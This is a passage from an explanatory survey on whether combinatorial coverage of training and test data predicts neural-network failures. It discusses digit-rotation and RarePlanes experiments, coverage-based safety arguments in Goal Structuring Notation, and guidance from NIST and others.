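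Cody and colleagues also compared two training sets, one of 9,000 digits rotated by 15° and one of 12,000 digits at 0°, 15° and 30°. On 30,000 test images of digits rotated by 30°, 45° and 60°, the broader set reduced the number of uncovered images from 1,337 to 232 and raised overall accuracy from about 73% to 84.5%. The paper attributes the higher accuracy to better coverage. But even if accuracy on the 1,105 newly covered images had risen from 30% to 85%, overall accuracy would have risen by only about two points, so most of the gain was on images that the narrower set already covered. A more likely reason is that the broader set included digits at 30°, one of the test angles.

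Retraining the upright-digit network gave a different result from the plane experiment. When Cody and colleagues continued training it on only uncovered images, its accuracy did not improve, and mixing such images into a random sample made the sample less useful. Images from the wider uncovered regions did help. The researchers suggest that the strictly uncovered images are odd cases, and that learning from scattered odd cases distorts the network's decisions on other images. The plane experiment may have avoided this distortion because it mixed the unusual images with 22,000 ordinary ones.

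Li and colleagues found no correlation between neuron-based coverage and the number of natural test inputs that a network gets wrong. Cody and colleagues present their results as a refutation of this finding, but both results can be true. Li and colleagues measured the network's neurons, whereas Cody and colleagues compared properties of two datasets and deliberately made one of them unlike the training data. Li and colleagues also argued that most possible combinations belong to adversarial inputs, and Cody and colleagues allow that this may be true of DeepGauge and DeepCT.

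### Removing one combination at a time

In all these comparisons, the datasets differ in many ways at once. Lanus, Lee and Freeman reported a better-controlled experiment in 2024, using RarePlanes, a collection of satellite images of aircraft. They trained networks from scratch, each on data that left out a different combination of image conditions, and tested them all on the same set of images, which contained every combination. They kept the network design and the amount of training data the same. If a network does worse on images with the combination left out of its training data, the omission is the likely cause.

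Below, precision is the share of reported aircraft that are real, and recall is the share of real aircraft that the network finds. The figures are p-values, so a small one means the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Condition | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Type of landscape | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |
| Hour of day | 0.0029 | 0.0011 |
| Image resolution | 0.030 | 0.024 |
| Season | 0.15 | 0.038 |
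| Satellite's viewing angle | 0.64 | 0.24 |

Gaps involving landscape and hour of day clearly mattered. The results for resolution and season are less certain, because the researchers made many comparisons and a few p-values should fall below 0.05 by chance. The p-values don't measure how large the differences were. Lanus and Freeman point out that a coverage score can mislead if it includes conditions that don't matter or leaves out ones that do. If the viewing angle really has no effect, varying it could raise a dataset's coverage without making the network more reliable.

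*Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* (Lanus, Lee and colleagues, 2025) questions whether including a combination in the training data once is enough, because a model learns through repetition and a single occurrence may have no effect on its behaviour. In a pilot study with several older machine-learning methods, making some combinations more frequent than others sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it. Adding more data did not always remove the effect.

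*Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) acknowledges that the usefulness of these measures has depended heavily on the dataset. This is consistent with the results on digits, where coverage and error were unrelated until the researchers added a property that responds to rotation. The group has since moved on to other topics. A publication list, *Data Assurance for AI Test and Evaluation*, includes 2025 papers on bias in face-recognition datasets and on the robustness of large language models, but no study that follows a released system.

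These experiments also don't directly address test completeness, because they mostly examine whether the training data cover the conditions in which a network will operate. A combination missing from the training data can cause the network to fail, while omitting it from a test set can only leave a failure undetected. The RarePlanes result is indirectly relevant to testing because it identifies conditions that a test set should vary. But none of the experiments compared a well-covered test set with a poorly covered one to see which better predicted failures in use.

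### Coverage in a safety argument

Without evidence from use, developers have to argue that a network is safe enough from what they can check beforehand. Cheng and colleagues organise this argument with Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that breaks a claim into smaller claims until each one is small enough to support with evidence. Their top claim is that the network functions correctly, on the assumption that the ordinary software and hardware have no faults. They divide it by stages of development:

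| Stage | What the developer has to show | Evidence from the toolbox |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | The data cover all operating scenarios | Scenario projection coverage and suggested new scenes |
| Training | The network is accurate, and bases its answers on the right parts of the image | Accuracy in different scenarios, and tests that hide part of the image |
| Testing | It withstands known disturbances and obeys its specification | Noise tests and formal verification |
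| Operation | Its decisions resemble cases from training | The activation-pattern monitor |

The weak step is in the first row. The claim is about all operating scenarios, but the evidence is coverage of pairs. In the motorway example, nine scenes can cover every pair while leaving 63 of the 72 scenarios out. To close the gap, a developer would need a reason to believe that no important failure depends on three or more conditions, and the diagram has no place for one. (Cheng and colleagues say that it may be incomplete and that others can extend it.)

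Neither industrial project tested this step. Sahu and colleagues skipped scenario coverage for the eye photographs because they had few labels, and for the tunnel because conditions there vary so little that the team could control the variety by hand. They also chose their measures in discussions with the developers instead of working through the diagram. They used their neuron coverage results to shrink one network and recommend shrinking the other, not to collect better tests.

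A safety argument based on coverage can also go out of date. Lanus and Freeman note that checking the data for completeness before release requires knowing the operating environment fully, and that coverage may no longer be complete if the environment changes. If a tunnel operator installs new lights, the old score is still correct for the old test images, but those images no longer represent the tunnel.

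Official guidance, such as EASA's for aviation, calls for something like completeness without settling how to measure it. According to Lanus and Freeman, the US Department of Defense requires its AI systems to have explicit, well-defined uses and to be tested throughout their life. They also cite guidance from MITRE, a US research organisation, that the adequacy of such tests is hard to establish because an AI system's requirements are often implicit in its training data and the conditions that affect it may not be known in advance.

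NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems CT4AIES*, a joint project with Virginia Tech, takes the firmest position, that assuring an autonomous system requires measuring how well the test environment covers real-world conditions. It calls existing statistical and structural coverage measures "terribly inadequate" for many of the challenges. To fill this gap, NIST is developing combinatorial measures of the input space, which it helped invent. The project overview gives no failure data from systems in use and sets no score that a developer must reach.
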